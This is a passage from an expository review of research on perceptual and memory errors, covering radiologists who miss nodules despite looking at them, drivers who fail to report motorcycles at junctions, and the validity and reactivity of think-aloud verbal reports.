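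The split also changes when an image contains more than one abnormality, since finding the first makes people more likely to miss the second. Wu and Wolfe describe a chest X-ray study in which very few of these misses were search errors, 35% were recognition errors and 58% were decision errors. But when people without medical training searched for faint letters, search errors were the most common. The researchers attributed another 24.3% of the misses to the first target using up working memory, a cause the 1978 scheme does not include.

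### The gorilla in the lung

The best-known case in radiology of looking without registering comes from an experiment by Trafton Drew, Jeremy Wolfe and others. They asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. Wu and Wolfe report that 20 of the 24 did not notice it.

The gorilla was visible across five slices, and people detected it easily in several control conditions. The 20 radiologists who missed it spent nearly six seconds on average looking at those slices, and their gaze rested on the gorilla itself for an average of 329 milliseconds. Wu and Wolfe conclude that most of these misses were recognition errors. They are probably right, but that average could include some radiologists who never fixated the gorilla and others who looked at it for much longer. To classify the misses, a researcher needs each radiologist's viewing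 time.

The usual explanation is inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because they are attending to something else. The radiologists were looking for small, round, white spots, and a gorilla has none of those features. Radiologists have objected that gorillas don't occur in lungs, so missing one is weak evidence about how radiologists miss disease.

Later experiments answered this objection. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024), a review, found five papers on the effect in radiology, some of which used real medical findings such as a large breast mass. In one experiment, 50 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, and 66% failed to report a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across in the final case. When another 30 radiologists searched for a broader range of abnormalities, only 3% missed it. The second group's results confirm that radiologists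 could see and recognise the mass. Most of the difference came from what the first group had been told to look for, so an analyst who finds a recognition error should also check what the person was searching for.

### Whether a long look is a considered rejection

The scheme's weakest step is the last, which treats a long look at an unreported nodule as a sign that the radiologist considered and rejected it.

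Carmody and colleagues provide the best early evidence for this step. They tracked the eyes of four radiologists who searched ten images in each of six sessions. The researchers looked for comparative scans, in which the eyes rest on a nodule, jump at least 5 degrees away and then return. Radiologists made these scans for 19% of the nodules they reported with high confidence, 55% of those reported with moderate confidence and 83% of those reported with low confidence. They also made them for 86% of the nodules they fixated but didn't report. They seem to have compared doubtful spots with normal structures, such as the ends of ribs, and to have treated the nodules they missed much like the ones they were least sure about.

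On normal images, 1.7% of eye movements fitted the pattern. This figure can't be compared directly with the 86%, which is a share of nodules, because a radiologist makes many eye movements per image.

The same laboratory later interpreted long looks differently. In *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images*, Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel (1993) report that gaze stayed for an average of 2.44 seconds on regions with a missed tumour, compared with 2.76 seconds for reported tumours and 0.51 seconds for regions without a tumour. They suggest that parts of the missed tumour attracted the radiologist's attention, but that the radiologist didn't recognise them as belonging to a tumour. If so, many "decision errors" are recognition errors with long gaze times.

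Image difficulty is another possible explanation. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (2021) points out that a single dwell threshold may misclassify errors, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. In another experiment, Carmody and colleagues told three experienced viewers where to look and showed them each image for 60 to 480 milliseconds. Detection of nodules stopped improving after 180 milliseconds. At 480 milliseconds, the viewers recognised all the most visible nodules but only 53% of the faintest.

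A fixed threshold can therefore misclassify errors in both directions. A radiologist might recognise a clear nodule in 200 milliseconds, dismiss it and move on, and the scheme would classify that as a recognition error. Another might stare at a faint nodule for two seconds without recognising it, and the scheme would classify that as a decision error. The viewers in the experiment knew where to look, so the times would probably be longer in an ordinary search, but the problem would remain.

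People can look at a nodule for a long time without recognizing it, and novices show this most clearly. Donovan and Litchfield tested 40 people, including ten with no experience of medical images and ten experts, on 30 chest images, half of which contained nodules. The novices made more errors of all three types. Some looked at a nodule for more than a second without marking it. The scheme counts this as a decision error, as it would for a consultant radiologist, but the novice may not have known what a nodule looks like. Novices and experts spent similar amounts of time looking at nodules, but the experts were far better at identifying them.

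A long look may also reflect processing without awareness. DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists*, tested six experienced radiologists and six people without medical training. Everyone searched 18 chest CT scans, nine of which contained 16 nodules in total. The radiologists missed 59% of the nodules on average. Their gaze stayed on the missed nodules for an average of 228 milliseconds, compared with 175 milliseconds for the same locations on normal scans (p = .005). Their pupils, which widen with arousal, were also larger (an average area of 1,446 pixels compared with 1,349, p = .04). DiGirolamo and colleagues conclude that the radiologists' visual systems detected nodules that the radiologists didn't consciously recognise, and that this ability comes from their training.

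The first conclusion is plausible, but a radiologist who briefly wondered about a spot would also look at it longer. To rule that out, researchers need to show that the radiologist never consciously considered the spot, and the lack of a report of such a thought doesn't show this.

The evidence about training is weaker. The untrained group showed no significant difference in either measure, but with only six people the study could easily have missed a real one. Their average pupil area differed by 288 pixels between missed nodules and normal tissue, which was about three times the radiologists' difference and in the opposite direction, but was not statistically significant (p = .23). To show that training matters, researchers would have to test whether the two groups differ.

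An average look of 228 milliseconds is well below every threshold in use. If the finding holds, a nodule can affect a radiologist's gaze even when the miss would count as a recognition error under the scheme.

Researchers can still use the scheme to separate nodules that a radiologist's gaze never approached from those it did approach, as long as they report the radius they used. To divide the second group further, they need other evidence, such as what the radiologist says when asked about the spot right after the search.

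### Showing radiologists where they looked

In 1990, Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski tested a remedy that doesn't depend on what a long look at a missed tumour means. If radiologists tend to dwell on the tumours they miss, a computer can use their gaze to pick out places to check again. After a first search, the computer drew a circle 5 degrees across around each place where gaze had stayed for more than 1,000 milliseconds. The radiologists then looked at the image again.

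Krupinski and colleagues report that detection performance improved by 16% on a measure that accounts for both correct reports and false alarms. Compared with a second look without circles, correct reports rose by 20% and false alarms fell by 27%. The radiologists were therefore better at distinguishing tumours from normal tissue, not just more willing to report tumours.

The improvement may not have come from the gaze data. In 1991 the same researchers circled places that were likely to contain tumours, without using gaze, and performance rose by 21%. In 1993, Krupinski and colleagues investigated why circles help. Five trainee radiologists searched images with very faint tumours for 15 seconds and scored 0.50, which is chance level on a scale where 1 is perfect. They scored 0.61 when two lines marked where to look before the image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and 0.77 when the image also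 had a circle around that place. The circle seems to reduce interference from the surrounding anatomy, but trainees were worse at detecting tumours outside it than inside it.

Gaze can still help choose where to put the circles. In the 1991 experiment, the researchers selected likely tumour sites themselves, but in a clinic nobody knows where the tumour is. A fairer test would compare circles around places the radiologist looked at for a long time with the same number of circles around equally suspicious places they looked at only briefly.

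Two 2017 papers, one by Drew and Williams and the other by Peltier and Becker, found no benefit from gaze feedback. Wu and Wolfe cite both as evidence that telling people where they have fixated may not be very useful. This doesn't contradict the 1990 result, because the feedback was different. A record of where people have looked mainly helps them find areas they haven't searched, while a circle around a place that held their attention prompts them to reconsider something they have already examined.

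A record of past fixations seemed likely to help, because people often misjudge where they have looked. In one experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. Carmody and colleagues report that radiologists, too, leave large parts of the lung unexamined while believing they have searched it adequately.

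Radiologists who look at more of an image don't reliably find more disease. Carmody and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists viewed chest films in six separate sections, which ensured they covered more of each film. They found no more nodules than when they viewed the whole film, and they raised 37% more false alarms. The sections may have stopped them from comparing a suspicious spot with the rest of the chest. Experts also tend to look at less of an image than beginners, because they have learned which parts they can skip. A system that required full coverage would slow them down and might not reduce their errors.

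Newer methods use gaze or image analysis to point to specific places in a scan. DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules*, trained a machine-learning system on radiologists' looking times and signs of arousal, without giving it the scan or the radiologists' reports. It located 78% of the nodules the radiologists had missed. The system could be a useful second check, but that depends on how many healthy spots it also flags, since flagging the whole lung would locate every nodule.

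AI systems that analyse the image itself are another option. Unlike circles based on long looks, they can point to a lesion that the radiologist never looked at. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes an eye-tracking study by Jesse Gommers and colleagues, in which radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support and gave more of their attention to suspicious areas.

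## Separating looking, seeing and remembering in driving

A driver at a junction has to look at an approaching motorcycle, register it, and remember it for a second or two, because they also have to check the other direction and are often looking somewhere else when they pull out. A radiologist, by contrast, can keep looking at a suspicious spot until they decide what to do about it.

Researchers have traditionally called many junction crashes "looked but failed to see" errors. *Understanding the ‘Look but Fail to See’ Error* (Robbins, 2019) describes the typical case, in which a driver pulls out in front of another road user, such as a motorcyclist, but reports having checked carefully. Because the label depends on the driver's own account, it can also be applied to drivers who never fixated the motorcyclist, or who registered the motorcyclist and then forgot. An eye tracker can identify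 the drivers who never fixated the motorcyclist. To tell forgetting from a failure to register, a researcher also has to test what the driver was aware of, and when.

David Crundall, a psychologist who worked on the Department for Transport review, later studied how riding experience affects the first two steps in its list, looking at a motorcycle and realising what it is. *Why do car drivers fail to give way to motorcycles at t-junctions?* (Crundall and colleagues, 2012) compared novice drivers, experienced drivers and "dual drivers", who also ride motorcycles. They watched clips of a car approaching a junction and decided when to pull out. The dual drivers responded most safely, but all three groups were equally quick to fixate the approaching motorcycles. The experienced drivers then looked at motorcycles for less time than at cars. They may have needed less time to process a motorcycle,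 or they may have looked away early because they didn't realise what it was. Only the second would be an error, but their gaze would be the same in both cases.

Riding experience can also affect how soon people spot a motorcycle. In a virtual reality experiment, Nottingham Trent University's *Motorcycles in the mind's eye* (2025) found that dual drivers, who both drive cars and ride motorcycles, were faster than other drivers to spot a motorcycle overtaking stationary traffic. Those who only drive may not expect a motorcycle there, though all drivers know which way to look at a junction.

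### A memory test as the driver pulls out

Robbins and colleagues tested awareness in a simulator built around a real car. Drivers approached a crossroads with one vehicle coming from the left and another from the right. On some trials the screens suddenly went white, and the driver had to say which vehicles had been there and point a laser at where each had been.

The first of three studies tested drivers when they reached the junction. Thirty drivers took nine tests each on the main scenes and failed to report a vehicle in 20 of the 270 tests. Fourteen of these vehicles were motorcycles, although only a third of the tests included one. However, some of these drivers may have had less need to remember the traffic because they intended to wait for it to pass.

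The second study therefore tested drivers only when they had decided to pull out. Robbins and colleagues first estimated how far away the traffic had to be for each of 30 drivers to pull out about half the time. They then had vehicles approach from that distance and stopped the simulation as the driver began to cross. Each driver took two tests with a motorcycle, and in eight of these 60 tests (13%) the driver didn't report the motorcycle. Only one driver failed to report a car. The eye tracker still showed only which side of the junction drivers had looked at.

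In the third study, 45 drivers did the same task wearing eye-tracking glasses. They failed to report the motorcycle in 16 of 90 tests (18%), and in 11 of those 16 they had fixated it. Drivers can therefore fail to report a motorcycle they have fixated, even when they are about to pull out in front of it. The sample is too small to establish that most of these failures follow a fixation (the 95% Wilson interval for 11 out of 16 is about 44% to 86%).

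Robbins and colleagues call the 11 cases "saw but forgot" errors and use "looked but failed to see" only for the five without a fixation. The second label is confusing, because those five drivers looked towards the junction but not at the motorcycle. In terms of the seven stages, they probably failed to look at the cue, although one of them could have noticed it in peripheral vision and then forgotten it.

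The evidence for forgetting comes from what the 11 drivers did after they looked at the motorcycle. Robbins and colleagues compared each driver's failed test with one in which the same driver reported a motorcycle. The number and length of fixations on the motorcycle didn't differ significantly. But when drivers failed to report it, they made an average of 1.55 large head movements between their last fixation on it and pulling out, compared with 0.64 when they reported it. That interval was also longer, at 2.2 seconds compared with 1.0.

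A driver's actions after looking at a motorcycle can't change how well they took it in at the time, but they could fill the driver's short-term memory with new views. Drivers commonly looked towards the motorcycle, then at the car on the other side, then at the road ahead. Robbins and colleagues suggest that the later views sometimes overwrote the memory of the motorcycle.

The head movements in the simulator are probably realistic. In Robbins's thesis, drivers moved their heads about as far and as often on real roads in Nottingham as in the simulator. But their fixations were shorter on the road, so the simulator is a less reliable guide to how long drivers look at things.

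### Whether drivers registered the motorcycle

The evidence for "saw" in "saw but forgot" is weak, because a fixation of 60 milliseconds doesn't prove that the driver registered the motorcycle, just as fixating on the gorilla didn't prove that the radiologists had registered it. Robbins and colleagues acknowledge this. They tested each driver only once per trial, as the driver pulled out, so they have no evidence that the driver could have reported the motorcycle a second earlier. Under the cautious rule for assigning errors, the 11 cases belong to "registered or retained".

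The similar fixations are also inconclusive. Robbins and colleagues planned the study to detect only large differences in gaze, and 11 pairs of trials could easily miss a moderate one.

The extra head movements might also result from failing to register the motorcycle. Drivers had learned to expect two vehicles, so someone who had noticed only the car might keep looking for the other one. Robbins and colleagues reply that drivers usually looked from the motorcycle to the car to the road ahead, which doesn't look like a search for something missing. That is reasonable, but it relies on what drivers typically did and doesn't compare the order in which they looked in failed and successful tests.

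Distance is harder to rule out. In the failed tests, drivers last looked at the motorcycle about 1.2 seconds earlier than in the successful ones. If it was travelling at 30 mph, the speed in the first study, it would have been about 15 metres further away, so it would have looked smaller and been harder to recognise. Robbins and colleagues found that failures were unrelated to the distance at which each driver was willing to pull out, but that doesn't rule out an effect of the motorcycle's distance at the last fixation.

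*Short term memory and peripheral vision at junctions* (Chapman, Orhan and Moore, 2023) gives better evidence for forgetting. Thirty-six drivers sat in front of three large screens showing still pictures of a junction. They turned to look left, ahead, right and then left again, and decided at each screen whether to cross. They could cross safely only if neither the current screen nor the previous two showed an oncoming vehicle.

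When the only oncoming vehicle was on the screen in front of them, drivers wrongly chose to cross 6% of the time. The error rate rose to 11% when the vehicle was on the previous screen and 22% when it was on the one before that. A driver who fails to register a vehicle should make the error straight away, so the 6% gives a rough estimate of failures to register. The remaining errors must come from something that happened after the driver looked away.

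That something is probably forgetting, but a driver could also remember the vehicle and lose track of whether it was on one of the last three screens. The task was much harder than ordinary driving, with 432 of these decisions in the main block, so real drivers would forget far less often.

In a second experiment, with 32 drivers, Chapman and colleagues separated the effects of time and traffic. Drivers' memory was worse when the three screens contained more vehicles, but which screen they had to remember made no significant difference in these tests. This supports the idea that memory suffers because other vehicles interfere with it, not because it simply fades.

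Neither experiment explains why most of the unreported vehicles in the simulator were motorcycles. When motorcycles were rare, as they are on British roads, drivers remembered them better than cars. Chapman and colleagues suggest that drivers forget cars just as easily, but that a large moving car can catch their attention again from the corner of the eye. Their results don't support this, because drivers did no better when the other two screens stayed visible. However, the pictures didn't move, and a moving vehicle might have been easier to notice.

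### Recognition of things drivers had fixated

Another way to study what drivers register is to show them pictures afterwards and ask which things they passed. A researcher can then work out how often they recognise the things they fixated:

recognition given fixation = number fixated and recognised / number fixated

The measure includes only what the driver looked at. If it falls while the amount of looking stays the same, the problem must have arisen after the eyes reached the object.

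Strayer, Drews and Johnston (2003), in *Cell Phone-Induced Failures of Visual Attention During Simulated Driving*, combined eye tracking with a memory test to study hands-free phone calls. Twenty students drove through a simulated suburb past 30 billboards, half of them while talking on the phone. They didn't know a memory test would follow. They fixated 66% of the billboards when only driving and 62% when talking, which isn't a significant difference. But they recognised 50% of the billboards they had fixated when only driving and 24% of those they had fixated while talking. The gap remained after Strayer and colleagues adjusted for how long each person had looked at each billboard.

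The phone call clearly affected something other than where people looked. But the memory test came after the drive, so the students might have seen the billboards but failed to store them in memory. Billboards also don't matter for driving, so a driver could sensibly ignore them during a call while still watching for motorcycles.

Strayer and colleagues addressed the memory problem in another experiment. Thirty students followed a moving target on a screen with a joystick while words appeared on the target for half a second each. Later, the students identified words as they gradually emerged from behind a mask of dots. People usually do this faster for words they have already processed, even if they don't remember them. Compared with new words, the students were 138 milliseconds faster at identifying words that had appeared while they were only tracking the target, but only 76 milliseconds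 faster at identifying words that had appeared during a phone call. The difference is small but suggests that the call weakened the initial processing of the words.

A measure taken during the task, which doesn't depend on later memory, gives similar results. In *Cell Phone Induced Perceptual Impairments During Simulated Driving*, by Strayer, Drews and colleagues, people deep in a phone conversation were more than twice as likely to miss simulated traffic signals at the centre of their gaze. Some may have noticed a signal and failed to respond, but together with the word experiment, this result makes a failure to register the signals the most likely explanation for at least part of the effect.

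*Measuring Driver Perception* (Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee, 2020) tried the measure on real roads. Thirteen drivers made 91 left turns at busy junctions in Delft, in a car that tracked both their eyes and the surrounding traffic. After each turn they parked, looked at a set of pictures that included decoys, and picked out the road users they had just encountered. An annotator judged which road users had mattered for the turn. The table gives the results for those road users, counting one as fixated if the driver's gaze came within 2 degrees of it.

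| Relevant road users | Number fixated | Recognised after a fixation | Number not fixated | Recognised without a fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 257 | 103 (40%) | 96 | 33 (34%) |
| Cars | 191 | 63 (33%) | 50 | 18 (36%) |
| Bicycles | 48 | 29 (60%) | 35 | 10 (29%) |

Some of these answers could be lucky guesses, since drivers wrongly picked 6.7% of the decoys. A simple correction for guessing is (r − f) / (1 − f), where r is the recognition rate and f is the rate of picking decoys. It reduces the 40% to about 36% and the 34% to about 30%.

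A fixation seems to have made little difference overall. Before correction, the gap is 6 percentage points in favour of fixated road users, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to 17 points. This interval is too narrow because it treats road users encountered by the same driver as independent.

The overall figure also combines different results for bicycles and cars. Drivers recognised bicycles about twice as often when they had fixated them, but fixating a car made no difference to whether they recognised it. This may be because cars look alike. The mistakes that Stapel and colleagues show include a silver Volkswagen that a driver wrongly picked and a silver Toyota that a driver had passed but didn't pick. Someone can register a car well enough to avoid it but be unable to identify its picture a minute later. There were only 83 relevant bicycles, so a larger study is needed to confirm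 the difference.

Drivers may have registered some of the 60% of fixated road users they didn't recognise. They waited about a minute for the test, rated its difficulty 8.6 out of 10, and drove without any obvious unsafe behaviour. Recognition given fixation is more useful for comparing two conditions with the same test, as Strayer and colleagues did, than for estimating how much drivers register.

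### Freeze probes and hazard prediction

The white screens in the junction studies are freeze probes, in which the researcher stops a simulation, hides the scene and asks what was in it. The best-known version is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which also includes questions about what things mean and what will happen next.

A correct answer to a freeze probe is good evidence that the person registered the cue and still remembered it. A wrong answer could mean that the person didn't look at the cue, didn't register it or forgot it. Stapel and colleagues object that freeze probes measure recollection rather than awareness, and that they work only in simulators. Asking questions while the task continues avoids the long delay between the cue and the question, but it distracts the driver.

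Researchers can make freeze probes more informative by varying when they stop the scene. Suppose that drivers fixate the motorcycle on every trial. On half of the trials, the screens go white as soon as the driver looks away from it, and drivers report it 95% of the time. On the other half, the screens go white as the driver pulls out, and drivers report it 82% of the time. Then drivers failed to register the motorcycle about 5% of the time and forgot it another 13% of the time. The junction studies lacked the earlier test, and adding it would be the most direct way to settle whether those drivers forgot.

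The tests can change drivers' behaviour. In the first junction study, drivers who knew a memory test might come had longer fixations than a group who only drove, although the other measures of gaze and driving didn't differ significantly. Keeping the tests infrequent and unpredictable helps to limit this effect.

Hazard prediction tests address a later stage. The driver watches a clip filmed from inside a car, the clip stops as a hazard begins to develop, and the driver says what will happen next. In *What happens next?* (Jackson, Chapman and Crundall, 2009), experienced drivers predicted events more accurately than novices when the screen went black. Crundall found the same advantage in three further experiments, reported in *Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers*.

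The older hazard perception test measures how quickly someone presses a button when they see a hazard. A slow response could mean that the driver noticed the hazard late, or noticed it early but didn't think it dangerous enough to count. The button press also doesn't show which object the driver was responding to. A prediction test avoids both problems because the driver has to describe the event. *A novel driving assessment combining hazard perception, hazard prediction and theory questions* notes that the prediction format had outperformed the older one in recent studies using real video.

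Prediction tests still don't isolate projection completely, because a driver who never noticed the pedestrian by the parked van can't predict that the pedestrian will step out. Some versions therefore include separate questions about what the hazard is, where it is, what will happen next, and what the driver would do. If a driver identifies and locates the pedestrian but expects the pedestrian to stay on the pavement, the error probably arose in projecting forward. If the driver predicts that the pedestrian will step out but would keep the same speed, the driver has probably discounted the hazard.

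### Distraction and the corner of the eye

Recent work with dashcam videos suggests that looking straight at a hazard and missing it is fairly uncommon. In *Did you look at the moose?*, Song and Wolfe (2024) showed eight drivers 262 clips of near-collisions, each two to eight seconds long, and asked them where the hazard was. When drivers answered incorrectly, they had usually looked at the hazard too late or not at all.

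Wee, Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Driver gaze behaviour when monitoring for road hazards*, added a distraction. Twenty drivers watched 320 clips, sometimes while also monitoring a display away from the road. The second task increased misses both with and without a fixation on the hazard. About two thirds of the misses under distraction occurred without a fixation.

In the third junction study the proportions were roughly reversed, with a fixation in 11 of the 16 failures. The different tasks could explain this. The people watching clips saw the whole scene on one screen and reported the hazard straight away, so they had little to remember. The drivers at the junction had to combine views from several directions. An analyst therefore can't apply the share of errors at each stage in one driving task to another.

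The kind of distraction matters too. Strayer's drivers looked in nearly the same places during phone calls, but recognised less of what they had looked at. The display away from the road also took people's eyes off the hazard. Wee and colleagues tried to counter this by warning eight drivers when they had looked away from the road for too long. A 1.5-second limit rarely triggered warnings, while a 1-second limit triggered them often and may reduce misses. But such warnings can't help a driver on a hands-free call who is already looking at the road.

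The Delft study suggests how often drivers detect things from the corner of the eye. Drivers recognised 18% of the road users that their gaze never came within 10 degrees of, compared with 6.7% of the decoys. They may have looked directly at some of the road users they recognised, because the system couldn't record a fixation on a road user until the car's cameras had detected them.

### Spoken commentary

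In commentary driving, a driver says aloud what they notice, what they expect to happen and what they plan to do. Researchers can use this commentary to separate errors that look identical in a gaze recording. For example, a driver who fixates a motorcycle and says "moped on the right, plenty of time" has registered it, but has mistaken it for a moped and perhaps misjudged when it will arrive.

Commentary could also provide the evidence missing from the "saw but forgot" cases. If a driver says "bike on the right", looks the other way, and then can't report the motorcycle when the screens go white, they must have registered it and forgotten it.

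Speaking might keep drivers from forgetting motorcycles, which is the error under study. Robbins and colleagues proposed "see bike, say bike" as a safety measure, on the theory that a spoken word enters a separate verbal memory that later sights don't disturb. If that worked, drivers giving a commentary would forget fewer motorcycles than silent drivers, and a researcher who relied on commentary would underestimate how often drivers normally forget them.

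Chapman and colleagues tested the idea by asking half of the drivers in their second experiment to say "bike" whenever they saw a motorcycle or pedal cycle. Saying the word made no significant difference to their crossing decisions or their memory. This is weak evidence that speaking is harmless, because each group had only 16 drivers. The drivers who spoke also had to say "bike" for bikes that were moving away, and several felt that the word had little to do with the task.

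Giving a full commentary is more demanding than saying one word, and in 2014 Young, Chapman and Crundall reported that people responded more slowly to hazards while commentating. Commentary can still be useful in training, where learners comment on a clip and then compare their commentary with an expert's, because any benefit comes later, when they drive silently. For research, it is safer to take response times from silent trials and use separate commentary trials to find out what drivers noticed and how they understood it.

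## Collecting think-aloud reports without changing the task

A driver giving a commentary has to pick out hazards and name them, which may change how they drive. People thinking aloud have less to do, since they say only what they are already thinking. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether thinking aloud changes people's thinking, and about how far to believe what they say.

### What people can report

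Ericsson and Simon set out the standard theory in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), which they expanded into a book in 1984 and revised in 1993. The theory starts from short-term memory, which holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four at once. People can put these into words immediately, but to report anything earlier they must retrieve it from long-term memory. Ericsson and Simon estimate that storing a new item there takes eight to ten seconds, so a passing thought can be forgotten before it is stored.

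Some steps never enter short-term memory. People recognise a familiar object in about a tenth of a second, and they are aware of the result but not of the features that led to it. A radiologist may therefore identify a nodule but be unable to say what distinguished it from a blood vessel. People can also report few of the steps in skills they have practised for years.

The theory divides speech into three levels, according to how much extra work the person has to do.

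| Level | What the person does | Example | Expected effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says thoughts that are already in words | Speaking the running totals in mental arithmetic | None |
| 2 | Puts other thoughts into words | Describing a shape they are picturing | Slower, but with the same sequence of thoughts |
| 3 | Selects, explains or infers thoughts | Giving a reason for each action | The thoughts themselves may change |

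Ericsson and Simon place commentary driving at Level 3, because drivers have to keep checking whether what they are thinking about counts as a hazard.

Asking for reasons also belongs at Level 3. People often act without putting a reason into words, so they have to work one out when asked, which can lead them to plan more carefully. In 1962, Gagné and Smith gave people the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Those who had to give a reason for every move found shorter solutions and did better on a harder version afterwards. In 1971, Wilder and Harvey found the same improvement when people stated their reasons silently to themselves. The benefit therefore came from finding reasons, and saying them aloud added nothing.

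An improvement like this is a problem for a researcher studying errors, because a pilot who has to justify each action may catch the mistake the researcher wanted to observe. Asking for reasons can also change how people weigh information. Ericsson and Simon describe an unpublished study by Baranowski in which psychologists judged clinical profiles twice. The second time, some had to think aloud and answer questions whenever a judgement needed more explanation. They took two or three times as long as they did in silence. A statistical model of how the psychologists had weighed the information the first time also fitted this group's second judgements less well than those of the psychologists who stayed silent.

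### Running the session

The researcher first needs a setting in which speech doesn't affect events. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) point out that doctors who voiced every possible diagnosis would frighten their patients, so researchers give doctors written cases instead. De Groot's chess players likewise chose moves with no opponent listening. The flap mistake in the simulator would be a poor choice for a think-aloud study, because a first officer who said "we're too fast for that" would also be warning the captain.

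The instruction should tell people to concentrate on the task and say their thoughts aloud, without describing or explaining them to anyone. For example, a researcher might say, "Read this scan as you normally would, and say out loud whatever you are thinking. You don't need to explain it to me." The instruction shouldn't mention the critical cue or ask people to point out anything unusual.

People, especially students, are used to explaining themselves, so Ericsson and Simon recommend a few easy warm-up problems, such as multiplying 24 by 36 in your head. Someone thinking aloud properly will say fragments such as "carry the 2" and "one forty four". If they start explaining how multiplication works, the researcher should repeat the instruction and give them another problem.

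When people fall silent for more than a few seconds, the researcher reminds them to speak. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, used "Please tell me what you are thinking" and needed it only about once in 50 trials. "Keep talking" is shorter and less likely to start a conversation. Russo and colleagues advise relying on training and using few reminders, since a reminder can disturb the task. A researcher who knows where the cue is might give a reminder just as the cue appears, so it is safer to decide in advance how long a silence must last before a reminder is given.

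Researchers should save "why" questions until the session is over. A radiologist who is asked "Why did you ignore that spot?" learns that there was a spot worth noticing, and may search the remaining scans differently.

### Whether people know what influenced them

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often can't report what influenced their judgements. When asked, people give an explanation that seems plausible, and may believe they are remembering it.

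One of their experiments took place in a shop and was presented as a consumer survey. Fifty-two people looked at four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

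Nisbett and Wilson don't know why people preferred the pair on the right. They suggest that shoppers tend to look around before they choose, and so favour what they examine last. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several studies in which people preferred the middle of a row, so the preference isn't universal. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) goes further, and argues that Nisbett and Wilson's data could reflect what people thought the experimenter expected.

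Another experiment tested whether people know more about their own judgements than an outsider does. Nisbett and Bellows asked women to read a job applicant's file and rate her. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and asked the readers how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who hadn't seen the file, guessed the effects. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' accounts closely matched the real effects (a correlation of .94), but so did the outsiders' guesses (.98). For ratings of likeability, the readers' accounts didn't match the real effects (−.31), and the outsiders' guesses were about as inaccurate. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report shows awareness of an influence only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

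Ericsson and Simon accept most of these findings but attribute them to the way the questions were asked. In many of the studies, researchers asked people to compare themselves with others, and nobody has a memory of such a comparison. In the stocking study, for example, the effect of position appears only in the combined choices of many shoppers, so no single shopper had observed it. In other studies, researchers waited too long before asking, or asked people to generalise over many trials. Ericsson and Simon also point out that Nisbett and Wilson believe people know what they are attending to and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking, which is the kind of information a think-aloud report collects.

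This reply is convincing for the earlier stages, where the researcher wants to know whether the person noticed a cue and what they took it to mean, but less so for weighing. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, having learned a related pair raised the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember nearly all the pairs, yet they explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. They had noticed and remembered the cue but didn't know that it had influenced them.

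A doctor might read out a high potassium result, send the patient home, and later say they ignored the result because the sample was old. That may be the real reason, or it may have occurred to them only when asked. The same remark is stronger evidence if the doctor made it before deciding. To measure how much the result affects doctors' decisions, a researcher can compare their decisions on cases that differ only in whether the potassium is normal or high and whether the sample is fresh or old.

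### Tests of reactivity

To measure reactivity, researchers compare people who think aloud with people who do the same task in silence. In an early test in 1973, Karpf found that people who thought aloud solved as many problems as those who worked in silence but took about 50% longer, as the theory predicts for Level 2.

Russo and colleagues tested four tasks with 24 students. The first was to add three three-digit numbers mentally, and the second was to solve five-letter anagrams. In the third, students chose between two gambles, such as a .32 chance of $6.90 and a .54 chance of $4.30, by working out which was worth more on average. The fourth was Raven's matrices, in which they completed a pattern of shapes.

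Thinking aloud lowered students' accuracy by 14 percentage points in addition and raised it by 20 points in the gambles, but made no significant difference to accuracy in the matrices or anagrams. Students also took longer on all four tasks when thinking aloud, from 7% longer for addition and the matrices to 44% longer for the anagrams.

The theory can explain the result for addition, because speaking competes with the effort of remembering partial sums. The result for the gambles is harder to explain, because they involve numbers that people can easily say, so the task should have been safe. The matrices looked riskier, since students had to turn shapes into words, but thinking aloud didn't measurably harm their performance. Russo and colleagues suggest that students may have taken more care over the gambles because someone would hear their mistakes. They conclude that researchers can't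 yet predict which tasks are safe and should check each one.

Their own evidence is limited by the small number of students. Each student did each task under only one condition, so every comparison is between six students who thought aloud and six others who stayed silent. A few students who were unusually good at mental arithmetic could have shifted the results noticeably, even though each student completed 45 test trials.

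A 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best combined more than 90 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. On average, plain thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (r = −.03), but people who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed significantly better than people who worked in silence. Both kinds of speech tended to slow people down. The meta-analysis is the best evidence that the distinction between Level 2 and Level 3 matters, although Ericsson had helped to develop that distinction.

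Thinking aloud can change accuracy on individual tasks even when the average effect is near zero. When Russo and colleagues combined their four tasks, they also found no significant difference in accuracy, because a gain in one task offset a loss in another. A researcher studying a single task therefore needs to know the effect on that task.

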